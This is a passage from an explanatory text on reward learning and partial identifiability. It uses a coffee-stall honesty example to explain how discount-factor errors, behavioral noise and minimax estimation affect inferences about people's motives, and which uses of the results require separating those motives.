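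They prove that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, she cannot guarantee any error bound below 0.5 on her answer. The same holds if she is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Both results apply to perfectly and noisily rational planners, in any environment where actions make a difference.

Potential shaping shows why a small error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose a customer feels $90 of guilt when she takes a cup without paying and $100 of relief one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel. With a factor of 0.89, guilt outweighs relief by $1, or by $10 if both feelings are ten times as strong. The potential-shaping theorem puts no limit on the size of such offsetting rewards, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can leave a large net reward.

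Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate show that, for any planner whose behavior changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny deviation in behavior may lead the observer to infer a reward almost opposite to the true one. For example, a customer whose preference for paying over cheating is worth one cent behaves almost exactly like a customer whose preference for cheating over paying is worth one cent.

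These results describe the worst case, and the measure overstates some errors because it ignores the size of rewards. Reversing a one-cent preference counts as much as reversing a $100 one. Skalse and Abate also suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid part of the problem. If the owner can justify limiting the value of any delayed feeling to $5, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of a feeling one step later by at most 5 cents. If customers feel everything that matters at the moment they pay, the discount factor makes no difference.

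An observer who makes the common error of misjudging only how random people's choices are will still rank all policies correctly, because the error scales every reward she infers by the same factor. At the stall, it scales the inferred value of money too. But if the owner fixes the value of a dollar in advance and then guesses k, her error no longer cancels out, which is why the norm could be worth either $1 or $2 when she tried only one price.

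### Acting when several answers remain possible

Someone who has to make a decision can't always wait for the range to shrink. Most existing methods pick one reward that fits the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the action whose greatest possible loss, over all the rewards that still fit, is as small as it can be:

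best choice = the x that minimizes [max over r in F of loss(r, x)]

Here F is the identified set of rewards, and the loss depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer.

Their main result concerns an observer who wants to estimate how much more someone values one policy than another. Let M be the largest difference in value that any reward in F allows, and m the smallest. The best estimate is (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. An observer who picks an arbitrary reward from F could be wrong by as much as M − m, twice that bound. Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm for computing the estimate from limited data, and prove that the data and computation it needs grow only moderately with the size of the problem.

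In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and an observer has six pieces of evidence about her tastes. Given this evidence, the difference in how much she values two routes could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The best estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which could be off by as much as 0.82. The true difference is 0.39, so the estimate is fairly close, but the observer has no way to know that. Because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish which route Alice prefers.

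For a norm worth between $1 and $2, the same rule gives the midpoint, $1.50, which is wrong by at most 50 cents. The midpoint is best only if errors in both directions are equally harmful. If overestimating the norm by a dollar does three times as much harm as underestimating it by a dollar, the owner should act on $1.25. Her greatest possible loss is then 75 cents in either direction, since 3 × $0.25 = $2 − $1.25.

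The estimate that limits the worst possible error may be one that the data rule out. Suppose the owner knows that a customer has either $2 of respect for the rule and no concern for the seller, or the reverse. Acting as if each were worth $1 limits her possible error, but it matches neither possibility. Lazzati and Metelli note that a cautious choice of reward need not fit the evidence, so nobody should quote such a figure as a finding about motives. An observer with good reasons to think one possibility much more likely could also do better on average by using those probabilities instead of minimizing the worst possible error.

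### Which uses need the split

Some uses do not require separating the motives. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator does not need to know her true intentions. A machine that copies the stall's customers while everything stays the same needs only their payment rate. To predict payments at a new price, the owner also needs k and the total worth of the motives, but not how much each motive contributes. She can also predict what will happen if she takes down the camera again without knowing whether the effect comes from fear or from the norm, because she has already seen it.

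She needs the split when an incentive changes in a way she has not yet observed, such as when the camera breaks. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect economists can't predict from traders' present behavior alone. They also show that predicting behavior in a new environment sometimes takes less than the full reward, so an analyst should first work out which part the prediction depends on. For the broken camera, she needs to know the part due to fear of being caught, but not how the rest divides between the norm and concern for the seller.

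Advising a customer requires knowing what she believes and how she makes decisions, as well as what she wants, as shown by the example of the egoist who wrongly believed there was a camera. Misreading her can do harm. In the simulated kitchen, a partner meant to help misread its colleague and left it worse off.

A machine meant to adopt the community's norm without its selfishness needs an estimate of how much weight people give the norm itself. It should pay for coffee even when nobody could catch it, without also adopting the customers' fear of embarrassment. Suppose it gives the rule the same weight as the customers do, somewhere between $1 and $2. If coffee costs 80 cents, the machine should pay, because every value in that range exceeds the price. If coffee costs $1.50, the weight could be above or below the price, so the machine should ask.
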